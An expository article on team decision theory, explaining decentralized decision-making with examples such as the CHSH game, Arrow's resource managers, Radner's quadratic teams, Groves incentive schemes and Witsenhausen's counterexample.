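# Team decision theory, decentralized control and decision models with limited memory

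## What a team is and how it differs from a single decision-maker

In decision theory, a team is a group of decision-makers who share a goal but have different information. Team decision theory studies how such a group should act when its members cannot pool all their information first. The economist Jacob Marschak introduced the idea in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) as a "particularly simple form of organization", and developed it with Roy Radner for organizations whose members each decide once. In the late 1960s the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen began to study systems in which controllers act one after another. The same mathematics applies to devices that act on separate readings toward one goal. *Common Knowledge and Sequential Team Problems* (Nayyar and Teneketzis, 2019) mentions power networks, surveillance systems and teams of autonomous robots.

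### The formal definition

Varaiya (1972), in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, gives a compact version for a team of $n$ members. The state of the world, $s$, is random and has probability $p(s)$. Member $i$ observes $y_i = \eta_i(s)$, which is usually only a part of the state or an imprecise reading of it. The member's policy $\gamma_i$ is a rule that maps each possible observation to an action, $d_i = \gamma_i(y_i)$. A single payoff function $u(s, d_1, \dots, d_n)$ gives what the whole team receives. The problem is to find the joint policy, meaning a list of policies with one for each member, that maximizes the expected payoff:

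$$J(\gamma_1, \dots, \gamma_n) = \sum_s p(s)\, u\big(s, \gamma_1(\eta_1(s)), \dots, \gamma_n(\eta_n(s))\big).$$

Control theorists usually minimize an expected cost instead, which is equivalent. Members share the probabilities $p(s)$ as well as the payoff. Varaiya calls this crucial, because the framework does not allow members to hold different expectations about the world.

A single decision-maker in the same position would see $y_1, \dots, y_n$ together and could let every action depend on all of them. In a team, $d_1$ may depend only on $y_1$. The economist Kenneth Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, calls this condition informational feasibility, meaning that a decision cannot depend on more than its maker knows. The single decision-maker can use any joint policy open to the team, so pooling the information never lowers the best expected payoff and often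 raises it.

A team whose members see different information can do worse than a single decision-maker who sees all of it, as a small game shows. Two members each see only their own bit, 0 or 1, set by a fair coin, and each answers 0 or 1. They win by giving different answers if both bits are 1, and by giving the same answer otherwise. A single decision-maker who saw both bits and chose both answers would win every time. Two separate members can win at most three times in four, for instance by always answering 0. To win all three cases that require the same answer, the first member's answer to 0 must equal both of the second member's answers, and the second member's answer to 0 must equal the first member's answer to 1. All four answers are then equal, so the team loses when both bits are 1.

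Physicists call this the CHSH game, after the initials of its four inventors. Baruah, Teli and Kulkarni (2026) analyse it as a team problem in *Nonlocal Teams and Information Structures*. Members who measure a shared entangled quantum state can raise their chance of winning to about 85%, which is still lower than it would be if they pooled their information.

The game also shows why a team problem is harder to solve. A single decision-maker can pick the best actions for each pair of observations separately. In a team, the first member must take the same action on seeing a 1 whether the other bit is 0 or 1. The team therefore can't choose actions for each pair separately and has to search over whole policies.

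Team theory also differs from game theory, where each player has its own payoff and the players may want different outcomes. Radner (2018) places teams between games and individual decisions under uncertainty. A team has several decision-makers but no conflict of interest, so members have no motive to bluff or hide what they know. *Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2014) points out that the theory also does not have to model how members split the proceeds.

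### Policies agreed in advance

Although team members act separately, they can plan together. Arrow describes the team problem as choosing all members' decision rules jointly and in advance. At that stage nobody has observed anything, so everyone knows the same probabilities, the payoff and who will observe what. Equivalently, a designer who knows the model but none of the observations could choose a rule for every member. Each member then applies its rule to what it observes, and members exchange no messages unless the model provides for them.

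In Arrow's example, each manager holds an uncertain amount of one resource. A manager can put units into a joint product, which needs equal amounts of every resource, or into a specialized use with a fixed value per unit. Suppose there are two managers, and each independently finds one or two units with equal probability. One unit from each makes a joint product worth 1, while a unit in specialized use is worth 0.4.

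If the managers could compare stocks, both would put in the smaller of the two amounts, for an expected total of 1.45. Without contact, the best they can do is agree that each will put in exactly one unit, whatever the stock, which yields 1.40. Arrow proves that the best rule is generally to contribute what you have, up to a ceiling fixed in advance. Exchanging stock figures is therefore worth at most 0.05 to this team. Arrow computes such differences to compare them with the cost of communication.

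### Team-optimal and person-by-person optimal

A joint policy $\gamma^*$ is team-optimal if no other joint policy has a higher expected payoff $J$, so that $J(\gamma^*) \ge J(\gamma)$ for every joint policy $\gamma$. It is person-by-person optimal if no member can raise the expected payoff by changing only its own policy. This weaker condition requires that $J(\gamma^*) \ge J(\gamma_i, \gamma^*_{-i})$ for each member $i$ and each alternative policy $\gamma_i$, where $\gamma^*_{-i}$ stands for the other members' policies. A person-by-person optimal policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which all players have the same payoff.

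Team-optimality implies person-by-person optimality, but the converse fails even without any uncertainty. Let two members each choose A or B, with these payoffs to the team:

| | Member 2 chooses A | Member 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Member 1 chooses A** | 2 | 0 |
| **Member 1 chooses B** | 0 | 1 |

(A, A) is team-optimal, but (B, B) is still person-by-person optimal, because a member who switches to A alone takes the team from 1 to 0. The team gains only if both members switch. This would remain true if the 2 were 1,000, which is why Mahajan and Mannan warn that a person-by-person optimal policy can be arbitrarily bad compared with the best one.

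In this example, two people who had talked beforehand would be unlikely to choose B. But larger problems have too many joint policies to list, and a natural method is to improve one member's policy at a time. That method stops at (B, B) if it starts there.

Arrow's managers can get stuck in the same way. Suppose both follow the rule of putting everything they have into the joint product. A manager with two units could hold one back for a sure 0.4, but contributing it has an expected value of 0.5, because there is a one-in-two chance that the other manager also has a second unit. Neither manager can gain by changing alone, so the rule is person-by-person optimal. Its expected total is only 1.25, though, against 1.40 for the one-unit rule, because second units often go into the joint product with no partner and earn nothing. Radner proved in 1962 that, in a class of static teams with smooth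 and strictly concave payoffs, a person-by-person optimal rule is also optimal for the team. Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues (2014) recount this result in *On the Existence of Optimal Policies for a Class of Static ... Teams*. Arrow's payoff is not smooth, because it has a kink where the two contributions are equal.

### Who knows what, and when

A team's information structure specifies what each member knows when it acts. A team is static if no member's action affects what another member observes, as in the examples so far. In a dynamic team, at least one member's information depends on what another member does.

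Baruah and colleagues make the game of bits dynamic by changing what the second member observes. This member now gets a noisy signal of whether the first member's answer differs from the first member's bit, instead of seeing a separate coin. The first member's answer therefore affects both the payoff directly and what the second member can learn, and an answer that is good for one may be bad for the other. With enough noise, the signal becomes a coin flip and the team is static again.

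Most of the theory concerns sequential teams, in which the members act in an order fixed in advance and nobody's information depends on later decisions. The observation of member $i$ can then be written $y_i = \eta_i(s, d_1, \dots, d_{i-1})$. A sequential team has classical information if every later member knows everything that earlier members knew and did. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, introduced the classical pattern as the usual assumption of control theory: all actions at a given time rest on the same data, and data available once remain available later. Everything else is nonclassical. (Some authors use that word more narrowly and set static teams apart, along with partially nested ones, in which a member whose observation depends on another's action also knows what that other member knew.)

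When one person makes several decisions, classical information amounts to assuming perfect recall, or no forgetting. At each decision, the person knows all their earlier observations and decisions.

Nayyar and Teneketzis give a small example of what goes wrong when information is not classical. The state $s$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The first member sees $s$ and chooses $d_1$, either 0 or 1. The second member then chooses $d_2$ from 0, 1 and 2. The team's cost is $(s + d_1 - d_2)^2$, so the second member should match the sum $s + d_1$. If it knows both numbers, the information is classical and it can match the sum exactly, whatever policy the first member followed.

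Now let the second member see only $d_1$. There are at least two perfect joint policies:

- The first member copies the state, $d_1 = s$, and the second doubles what it sees, $d_2 = 2d_1$.
- The first member reverses the state, $d_1 = 1 - s$, so that the sum is always 1, and the second always chooses 1.

Each pair of policies has a cost of zero, but combining the first member's policy from one pair with the second member's policy from the other gives a cost of 1 every time. When the second member sees $d_1 = 1$, it should choose 2 if its partner copies and 1 if its partner reverses. It can't tell which from the observation alone, so it has to know its partner's policy.

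This difficulty does not arise with classical information, because what the last member should believe about the state depends on the recorded observations and actions, not on the rules that produced the actions. One can therefore use dynamic programming, the standard method for a single decision-maker who remembers everything, to find the best last decision for every possible history, then the best decision before that, and so on back to the start. The method does not carry over directly to nonclassical information, because the best policy for a later member depends on the policies of those who acted before.

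A person who forgets between two decisions faces the same formal problem as a team. The later decision cannot depend on an observation the person has forgotten, just as one team member's decision cannot depend on what only another member saw. If each decision counts as a separate member, the person is a team. Nayyar and Teneketzis note that the mathematics is the same whether or not the decision-makers are one physical entity.

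### Influence diagrams

An influence diagram is a graph that represents a decision problem. By convention, circles stand for chance variables, squares for decisions and diamonds for payoffs. An arrow into a circle means that the probabilities of that variable depend on whatever is at the arrow's tail. An arrow into a square means that the decision-maker knows the value at the tail when deciding. *Evaluating influence diagrams with decision circuits* (2012) gives a simple example in which a woman chooses whether to bring an umbrella. The weather and the umbrella both affect the payoff, but no arrow runs from the weather to the decision, because she has to choose based only on her beliefs about the weather.

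Hankimaa, Herrala and colleagues (2023), in *Solving influence diagrams via efficient mixed-integer programming formulations and heuristics*, use a diagram that is plainly a team. Several agents watch over a structure under an unknown load. Each reads its own imprecise sensor and decides whether to act against the load, and the payoff depends on who intervened and on whether the structure failed. With two agents it looks like this, with round brackets for chance, square brackets for decisions and angle brackets for the payoff (plain lines run downwards):

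```
                   (load)
                 /    |    \
      (reading 1)     |     (reading 2)
           |          |          |
        [act 1] --> (failure) <-- [act 2]
              \       |       /
                  <payoff>
```

The arrows into the squares show the information structure. Each decision has exactly one incoming arrow, from the agent's own sensor. If agent 2 acted second and learned everything agent 1 had known and done, the diagram would also need arrows from "reading 1" and "act 1" to "act 2", and the information structure would be classical.

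Standard methods for solving influence diagrams assume a single decision-maker who makes decisions in a fixed order and forgets nothing, so each decision has arrows from all earlier decisions and from the information available when they were made. Limited-memory influence diagrams, or LIMIDs, do not require all these arrows, and Hankimaa and colleagues observe that it does not matter whether an arrow is missing because of poor memory or a lack of communication. Similarly, *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis* represents a team whose members agree on beliefs and preferences as one rational individual with imperfect recall.

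## Marschak and Radner's team with a quadratic payoff

Economists usually explain decentralization by the cost of moving information. If a firm could send every fact to one office for free, that office could work out all the decisions. Yet Arrow remarks that the procedures economists designed for decentralized allocation exchanged messages until the result was as good as full information would allow, which makes sense only if messages cost almost nothing. Marschak introduced teams to account for this cost. A team's members communicate a fixed amount through fixed channels and do the best they can with that communication.

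Marschak built on the theory of the firm, game theory and the new mathematics of statistical decisions and communication. The US Office of Naval Research, especially its logistics branch, encouraged such work. Radner developed much of the mathematics, starting with *Team Decision Problems* (1955), a discussion paper he wrote with Marschak. He published a journal article with the same title in 1962. In *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), Marschak and Radner asked how to provide information efficiently and how to divide it among team members who share the same interests and beliefs.

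Radner separates the question of who should control which decisions and receive which information from the question of which decision rules are best once that is settled. The analysis has to start with the rules, because the value of a piece of information depends on how well the members would use it.

### A firm with one scarce resource

Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, describe a firm with one resource manager and $n$ enterprise managers. The resource manager knows how much of a raw material has come in and has to divide all of it among the enterprises. Each enterprise manager knows the current conditions in their own plant and chooses a production technique. If enterprise $i$ receives $K_i$ units and its manager chooses technique $L_i$, its output is

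$$2x_iK_i + 2z_iL_i - K_i^2 - L_i^2 - 2q\,K_iL_i,$$

where $x_i$ and $z_i$ are random conditions that only this manager observes. The firm wants the largest expected total. All quantities are departures from their averages, so they can be negative.

The last term makes the problem difficult. Unless $q$ is zero, the right technique and the right amount of material to deliver depend on each other. Different people make these two decisions, and neither knows everything the other knows.

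### The best rules for two members

The same payoff works for a team of two with one decision each. Member 1 observes $m_1$ and chooses $a_1$, member 2 observes $m_2$ and chooses $a_2$, and the team receives

$$u = 2m_1a_1 + 2m_2a_2 - a_1^2 - a_2^2 - 2q\,a_1a_2.$$

The readings $m_1$ and $m_2$ are Gaussian with mean 0, variance $s^2$ and correlation $r$. A high reading makes a large action worthwhile, and the squared terms give diminishing returns. Each action lowers the return on the other if $q$ is positive, as might happen when two branches draw on one warehouse, and raises it if $q$ is negative. We assume $-1 < q < 1$, which makes the payoff strictly concave.

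Suppose member 2 has settled on a policy. Member 1 sees $m_1$ and picks the action at which the derivative of the expected payoff is zero:

$$a_1 = m_1 - q\,E[a_2 \mid m_1].$$

So member 1 follows its own reading, then corrects for what it expects its partner to do. Now let member 2's policy be to multiply its reading by some constant $c$. The best forecast of $m_2$ from $m_1$ is $r\,m_1$, so member 1's best reply is $(1 - qrc)\,m_1$, which is again a constant times the reading. The two constants agree when $c = 1 - qrc$, and this gives the policies

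$$a_1 = \frac{m_1}{1+qr}, \qquad a_2 = \frac{m_2}{1+qr}.$$

With $q = r = 0.5$, the constant is 0.8. The members could also find it by improving their policies in turn. If member 2 starts with a constant of 1, member 1 replies with 0.75, member 2 with 0.8125, member 1 with about 0.797, and so on towards 0.8.

These policies are person-by-person optimal, but so was (B, B) in the table of A and B. We still have to show that the members could not do better by changing both policies at once.

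### Radner's theorem

Radner's theorem does that for a whole class of static teams. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures, and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2017) gives a modern version for costs. Restated for payoffs, its assumptions are that the actions are real numbers or vectors, that the payoff is concave and continuously differentiable in the actions except on a set of states with probability zero, and that the expected payoff has an upper bound.

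A joint policy is stationary if its expected payoff is finite and if, for each member and almost every observation, the conditional expected payoff has zero derivative with respect to that member's action. If certain other expectations are also finite, every stationary joint policy is team-optimal. If the payoff is strictly concave, the optimum is also unique.

The proof compares a stationary joint policy $\gamma^*$ with any rival $\gamma$. Let every member play the mixture $(1-t)\,\gamma_i^*(y_i) + t\,\gamma_i(y_i)$, where $t$ runs from 0 to 1, and let $g(t)$ be the expected payoff. Each member can carry out its part, since the mixture depends only on its own observation. In any given state the actions move along a straight line as $t$ grows, so the payoff is concave in $t$, and so is its average over states. The slope at the start is

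$$g'(0) = \sum_i E\!\left[\frac{\partial u}{\partial a_i}\,\big(\gamma_i(y_i) - \gamma_i^*(y_i)\big)\right],$$

with the derivatives taken at $\gamma^*$. To evaluate one member's term, average first over all the states that give this member the same observation. Among those states the change in its action is a constant, and stationarity makes the average derivative zero. Every term therefore vanishes, and $g$ starts out level. A concave function that starts out level can't rise afterwards, so $g(1) \le g(0)$ and the rival is no better.

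The argument holds only if the team is static. If member 1's action affects what member 2 sees, as in Witsenhausen's problem, mixing member 1's policies also changes member 2's observation, and the actions no longer move along a straight line.

In the table of A and B the team is static, but the actions are discrete, so there is no derivative to set to zero. Letting the members randomize makes their choices continuous, but the expected payoff is not concave, so the example still violates the theorem's central condition. If both choose A with probability $t$, the expected payoff is $1 - 2t + 3t^2$, which falls from 1 at (B, B) to 2/3 at $t = 1/3$ and then rises to 2 at (A, A). The joint policy at $t = 1/3$ is stationary, since neither member can gain alone, but it is worse than (B, B).

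Discrete actions are common in practice. De Waal and van Schuppen (2000), in *A Class of Team Problems with Discrete Action Spaces*, have in mind networked computers that each decide whether to run a task or pass it on. For integer decisions, they replace concavity with a discrete analogue, which lets them check in a class of two-member problems whether a person-by-person optimal policy is the best one and, if not, in which direction to search. Rounding the solution of a smooth version can miss the best integer decisions, because they can lie arbitrarily far from that solution.

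Arrow's managers got stuck because their payoff has a kink, where a joint policy can be person-by-person optimal without being stationary. Radner's *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* (1959) had shown how to find optimal policies for piecewise-linear payoffs by linear programming, which adjusts all the members' policies at once.

The example with two readings meets all the conditions, so the policies $m_i/(1+qr)$ are the best of all policies, including nonlinear ones. The same reasoning covers any static team with a quadratic, strictly concave payoff and Gaussian observations. Forecasts of one Gaussian variable from others are linear, so one can guess linear policies and solve for their coefficients, and the theorem then shows that these policies are optimal. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* contrasts Radner's linear solution with a proof by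 Tsitsiklis and Athans that the general problem, without such structure, is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

### What a message is worth

With the best policies in hand, it is possible to put a price on information. Multiplying each member's condition by its own action and averaging shows that the expected payoff equals $E[m_1a_1 + m_2a_2]$. When each member sees only its own reading, this comes to

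$$\frac{2s^2}{1+qr}.$$

If the members share both readings, member 1's best action is $(m_1 - q\,m_2)/(1-q^2)$, member 2's is the mirror image, and the team can expect

$$\frac{2s^2(1-qr)}{1-q^2}.$$

For $q = 0.5$ and $s = 1$ the values are:

| Correlation $r$ | Separate readings | Shared readings | Gain from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0 |

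A simpler version of the top row shows where the gain from sharing readings comes from. Let each reading be 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, which leaves the mean, the variance and the best rules unchanged. Without sharing, each member sets its action equal to its own reading. When both readings are 1, the two actions interfere with each other and the team's payoff is 1. With sharing, each member would reduce its action to 2/3, for a payoff of 1.33. When the readings are 1 and −1, the payoff is 3 without sharing. With sharing, the members would double their actions to 2 and −2, for a payoff of 4. The average payoff is 2 without sharing and 2.67 with it, as in the table.

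In general the gain from sharing is

$$\frac{2s^2q^2(1-r^2)}{(1-q^2)(1+qr)}.$$

The gain is zero if $r = 1$ or $r = -1$, because each member can then work out the other's reading from its own. It is also zero if $q = 0$, however surprising the readings are, because neither member would act differently after hearing the other's. The gain shrinks quickly as the interaction weakens. With $q = 0.1$ and $r = 0$ it is 0.02 on a payoff of 2, so even a small cost of sending a message could exceed it.

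The value of one message also depends on which others the team sends. When $r = 0.5$ and only member 1 passes on its reading, the best policies are $a_1 = m_1$ and $a_2 = m_2 - 0.5\,m_1$, with an expected payoff of 1.75. That one message adds 0.15 to the original 1.60, while messages in both directions add 0.40. If each message reduces the payoff by 0.18, sending one lowers the net payoff by 0.03, but sending both raises it by 0.04. A team that considered its channels one at a time would install neither. Radner's theorem rules out this kind of error in choosing actions, but not in choosing who tells whom.

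These figures are gains before subtracting costs, which the theory does not specify. In *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm*, Radner includes the costs of observing, communicating and computing. Groves and Radner compare only what different information structures could achieve and leave out the technologies that would process the information.

Missing information can also be priced state by state. In *Team Problems and Stochastic Programming*, Evstigneev, Vanaei and Zhitlukhin (2025) let each member's decision depend on all the facts, but add a charge or subsidy to the part of the decision that varies with facts the member can't see. For concave team problems that meet some further conditions, they prove that some prices keep the team's best policy optimal even though members may now use the missing facts. In the example with $q = 0.5$ and $r = 0$, the right subsidy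 on member 1's action is $m_2$ per unit. When $m_2$ is 1, reducing member 1's action slightly would raise the team's payoff at a rate of 1 per unit, and the subsidy exactly offsets this gain.

### Prices, demands and large teams

In the firm with one scarce resource, Groves and Radner compare four ways of communicating:

- Nobody communicates.
- The resource manager announces a price that reflects the supply. Each enterprise manager replies with the amount that would maximize the plant's profit at that price.
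- The resource manager announces the supply, and each enterprise manager reports both of the plant's conditions, $x_i$ and $z_i$.
- Everybody learns everything.

Exchanging a price for a demand does exactly as well as sending full reports to the resource manager. A demand conveys one number about the plant, equivalent to $x_i - q z_i$, which is all the resource manager needs. The condition $z_i$ affects the delivery only through the technique it leads to, and the demand already reflects that technique.

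What the enterprise managers still lack is knowledge of each other's demands. They choose their techniques without knowing exactly how much material they will get. To see how much this costs, suppose that the supply is fixed, all outputs count equally, $q = 0.5$, and $x_i - q z_i$ has variance 1. Groves and Radner's formulas then give these gains over no communication:

| Number of enterprises | Price and demands | Everybody learns everything | Shortfall |
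|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.14 | 1.33 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 11.61 | 12.00 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 131.56 | 132.00 | 0.44 |

The shortfall never exceeds 0.45, while the gain from communicating grows in proportion to the number of enterprises, so the shortfall drops from 14% to 0.3% of the full gain. In a large firm, the average demand of the other plants is almost certainly close to its expected value, so a manager who knows the supply and their own demand can predict the delivery quite well.

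Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, obtain a related result for a team that runs many processes. They assume that the resource manager already has full information and ask how much the team would gain if the process managers had it too. Under certain regularity conditions, the gain per process is approximately zero when the team is large.

That is a strong argument against telling everyone everything. In the quadratic firm, at least $n$ managers would need to hear something more, and the total gain from those messages stays below 0.45. If each message has a fixed cost, the total cost therefore exceeds the gain once $n$ is large enough. But both results assume that conditions in different plants are independent. If a heatwave raised demand at every plant, a manager facing high demand couldn't tell whether the others were too. Forecasts of deliveries would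 then stay poor however large the firm became, and the loss could grow with the number of plants.

The order of the messages also matters. Groves and Radner have the resource manager speak first and deliberately exclude the reverse order. If the enterprise managers sent their demands first, the price the resource manager announced in reply could reflect all the demands, and in the quadratic example that would be equivalent to complete communication.

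### Members with goals of their own

One objection to team theory is that people in organizations rarely all want the same thing. Groves and Radner explicitly set this problem aside and ask the reader to imagine a systems engineer who programs a set of computers, linked by channels of limited capacity, to maximize total output. But a human manager who cares only about their own plant has an incentive to exaggerate its need for material.

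Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, asks whether the head of an organization can pay its managers so that they behave as a team. One familiar method is to pay each manager a wage only for doing the right thing. This works, but the head would have to know what each manager did and should have done, and would then hardly need their reports. Another method is to give everyone a share of the total profit. This takes much less information, but a manager who performs badly lowers everyone's pay.

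Groves's own solution applies to organizations whose units affect one another only through the head's decisions. Each manager keeps their own unit's payoff. The head adds to this the other units' expected payoff, based on the messages received, and subtracts a fixed charge.

Suppose two units want the same machine for a day. It is worth 5 to the first and 3 to the second, and the head gives it to whichever reports the higher value. If the second unit's manager claims that it is worth 6, the manager gets the machine, which is worth 3, and no additional payment. If the manager tells the truth, the first unit gets the machine and the manager is paid 5, its value to that unit. The fixed charge is the same either way, so the manager does better by telling the truth. *Incentive-based Decentralization* states the general principle as charging each person what their choice costs everyone else, or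 paying them what it brings the others.

Groves proves that under such a scheme, each manager does best by sending accurate messages and taking the team-optimal decisions, as long as the others do the same. In the firm with the scarce resource, the head can present the payments as prices for the material. These prices generally differ between enterprises, but if the enterprises are identical, they all face the same rule, which is a quantity discount.

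This reply answers only part of the objection. Groves assumes that each unit's private information is independent of the others' and that managers cannot bargain over the pay rules. The payments also need not add up to what the organization earns. In the machine example, the two managers together receive 10, before the fixed charges, from a machine worth 5. The scheme also doesn't cover two members whose actions interact directly, like $a_1$ and $a_2$ above, because the units in Groves's organization affect each other only through the head. Profit-sharing would still apply to them, but it doesn't prevent bad coordination. If the members of the A and B team each receive a share of its payoff, (B, B) is still an equilibrium.

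Maskin (2001), in *Roy Radner and incentive theory*, adds that truth-telling schemes of this type require money to enter each person's utility as a separate, additive term. They also require that what others know not affect how much someone values the decision itself. Actions that nobody can observe are even more troublesome. In Maskin's example, two partners each choose whether to work, at a personal cost of 3. Their joint output is either 12 or 0. The chance of 12 is two in three if both work, one in three if only one does, and zero if neither does. It is best for both to work, since the expected output of 8 exceeds the total cost of 6.

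No way of splitting the output will get both partners to work. Working raises the chance of high output by 1/3, so it is worth a cost of 3 only if a partner's share is at least 9 higher when output is 12 than when it is 0. The two partners' differences would have to total at least 18, but there are only 12 units to divide. An outsider can solve this by adding 2 when output is high and taking 4 when it is low, which breaks even on average. Maskin credits the idea to Holmström, who used it to explain why firms have owners separate from their managers.

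More informative results can make the outsider unnecessary. Maskin changes the example so that output can be 12, 8 or 0, and so that 8 never occurs if partner 1 shirks and 12 never occurs if partner 2 shirks. Giving partner 1 all the output when it is 8, and partner 2 all the output when it is 12, is enough to make both work.

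## Witsenhausen's two-step problem, in which linear policies lose

Radner proved that linear policies are optimal in static teams with quadratic payoffs and Gaussian observations. Control theorists had a similar result for a single controller that acts many times. Some conjectured that nonlinear policies would never outperform linear ones in problems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, regardless of what each controller knew. In 1968 Witsenhausen disproved the conjecture with a problem in which two team members each act once.

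### One controller that remembers everything

In an LQG problem the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic and the randomness is Gaussian. In the standard version, a single controller chooses an action $u_t$ at each step $t$ and gets a noisy reading $y_t$ of the state $x_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = Cx_t + v_t.$$

The controller knows $A$, $B$ and $C$, while $w_t$ and $v_t$ are independent Gaussian disturbances. The cost adds up squares of the states and actions over all steps. If the controller remembers every reading and every action, its best policy is

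$$u_t = -L_t\,\hat{x}_t,$$

where $\hat{x}_t$ is the expected state given everything it remembers. A designer can calculate the gain $L_t$ as if there were no noise and the state were fully visible. The rule for computing the estimate, in turn, does not depend on the costs. Control theorists call this the separation of estimation and control.

Athans (1972), in *The Discrete Time Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Stochastic Control Problem*, recommended to economists and engineers a design method that divides the work in the same way. The designer first plans the inputs as if nothing were uncertain, then builds an estimator for the state, and then corrects the inputs using the estimated deviations from the plan. For nonlinear systems this gives only an approximate solution, but exact dynamic programming would have needed more memory than Athans could foresee any computer having.

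Separation works because the controller has a record of its own actions. Suppose it takes an imprecise reading of a temperature, raises the temperature by two degrees and takes another reading. It can subtract the two degrees from the new reading, which is then as informative about the original temperature as if the controller had done nothing. No choice of action makes later readings more informative. Başar calls problems with this property "neutral" in *Variations on the Theme of the Witsenhausen Counterexample*. The optimal policy is linear because the best estimate of a Gaussian variable is linear in the readings, and the action that minimizes a quadratic cost is linear in the estimate.

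As Witsenhausen pointed out, the proof covers only a single controller with perfect memory.

### The problem and its best linear policies

In Witsenhausen's problem, the initial state $x_0$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The first member sees $x_0$ exactly and moves the state by $u_1$, to $x_1 = x_0 + u_1$. The second member sees $y = x_1 + v$, where $v$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and gives an estimate $u_2$ of $x_1$. The team pays $k^2$ times the squared move plus the squared error of the estimate. The members therefore look for policies $u_1 = \gamma_1(x_0)$ and $u_2 = \gamma_2(y)$ that minimize

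$$J = E\big[k^2u_1^2 + (x_1 - u_2)^2\big].$$

The first member has perfect information but is penalized for acting, while the second can act without penalty but has only a noisy reading. In control terms, $u_2$ is a second move that should bring the state to zero. Everything except the memory matches the standard LQG problem. In a 2008 review of the problem, the control theorist Yu-Chi Ho recalled that Witsenhausen's result was "totally surprising" for this reason.

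The standard instance has $k = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 5$, so the state is usually several times larger than the noise. If the first member does nothing, the second member's best estimate is 25/26 of its reading, with an expected squared error of 25/26, or about 0.9615. If the first member cancels the state completely, the expected cost of the move is $k^2\sigma^2 = 0.04 \times 25 = 1$, and the second member can answer 0 without error.

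Between these two, the first member can keep a fraction $\lambda$ of the state, so that $x_1 = \lambda x_0$. Since $x_1$ is still Gaussian, the second member's best estimate is linear, and the total cost is

$$J(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)^2 + \frac{25\lambda^2}{1+25\lambda^2}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives an equation that factors into

$$(\lambda^2 - \lambda + 0.04)(\lambda^3 + 0.04\lambda - 0.04) = 0.$$

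The quadratic factor has roots 0.042 and 0.958. At both, $\lambda^2 + 0.04 = \lambda$, which reduces the error term to $\lambda$ and the total cost to $1 - \lambda + \lambda^2 = 0.96$. The cubic factor has one real root, near 0.303, where the cost has a local maximum of about 1.18.

So the best linear policies either leave the state almost unchanged or cancel nearly all of it, and they save less than 0.002 compared with doing nothing. In *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, Zhu and Başar (2026) derive the same pair of solutions in general. Both have a cost of $1 - k^2$ whenever $k\sigma = 1$ and $k$ is less than one half.

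### Moving the state to one of two positions

Now let the first member move every positive state to 5 and every negative state to −5. The average distance of $x_0$ from zero is $5\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 3.99, so the expected cost of the moves is

$$0.04\,E\big[(5-|x_0|)^2\big] = 0.04\,(25 - 10 \times 3.99 + 25) \approx 0.404.$$

The second member only has to tell 5 from −5. Suppose it answers 5 to any positive reading and −5 to any negative one. It makes a mistake only if the noise exceeds 5 units in the wrong direction, which happens about three times in ten million. Each mistake has a squared error of 100, but mistakes are so rare that they add only 0.00003 to the expected cost. The total is about 0.404, 58% less than the best linear cost. Ho's review gives the same two figures for this instance.

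A pair of positions close to the average distance of 3.99 has a lower cost than 5 and −5 because it requires smaller moves. Zhu and Başar calculate a cost of about 0.365 for the best pair.

| What the first member does | Cost of moving | Squared error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the state alone | 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Cancels the state | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Keeps 95.8% of it | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
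| Keeps 4.2% of it | 0.918 | 0.042 | 0.960 |
| Moves it to 5 or −5 | 0.404 | 0.000 | 0.404 |
| Moves it to 4 or −4 | 0.363 | 0.002 | 0.365 |

One such example is enough to refute the conjecture but does not identify the best policy. In *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Lu and Li (2026) prove that every optimal policy for the first member is nonlinear in this instance.

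### An action that is also a message

Suppose $x_0$ is 1. Moving it to zero would cost only 0.04, but the first member moves it to 5 at a cost of 0.64. The initial state lies between −5 and 5 in about 68% of cases, and in these cases the first member moves it further from zero. A controller that remembered everything would gain nothing by doing this.

It helps here because the second member has to estimate where the state is now, not where it started. The first member makes the new state easy to identify by leaving it only two possible positions, far apart compared with the noise. A linear policy can't do this, because multiplying a Gaussian variable by a constant only makes its bell curve wider or narrower. The second member's error stays close to 1 until the curve is about as narrow as that of the noise, and narrowing it that much takes nearly as much control effort as cancelling the state.

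Signalling means choosing an action partly to inform a later member. The first member has no separate channel, so it communicates through the state, and its action serves as both control and message. Witsenhausen described the designer's task as a compromise between keeping the first correction small and giving the second member an informative reading. Başar relates this to an older idea in control theory, associated with Feldbaum, that a controller may act both to steer a system and to learn about it.

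Signalling depends on the players sharing a goal. Başar considers a version in which the first player is still penalized for moving the state but wants the second player's error to be large. Both players then have linear equilibrium policies. In this respect the version with conflict is easier than the team problem, whose best policies have no known closed formula.

### What the missing memory costs

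Suppose next that the second member also knows $x_0$. The first member can then leave the state alone, and the second can give $x_0$ as its estimate. These policies are linear, ignore the noisy reading and reduce the cost to zero. The dynamics, the noise and the costs are unchanged, so the difference comes entirely from what the second member knows. Zhu and Başar extend this result to longer chains of controllers in which only the moves and the final state have a cost. If each controller knows what the earlier ones observed, the best cost is zero for a chain of any length.

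One person could also make both decisions. Someone who will remember $x_0$ has no reason to change the state at the first step, but someone who expects to forget it should spend effort then on making the state easy to read later, as people do when they leave a letter by the front door to remind themselves to post it.

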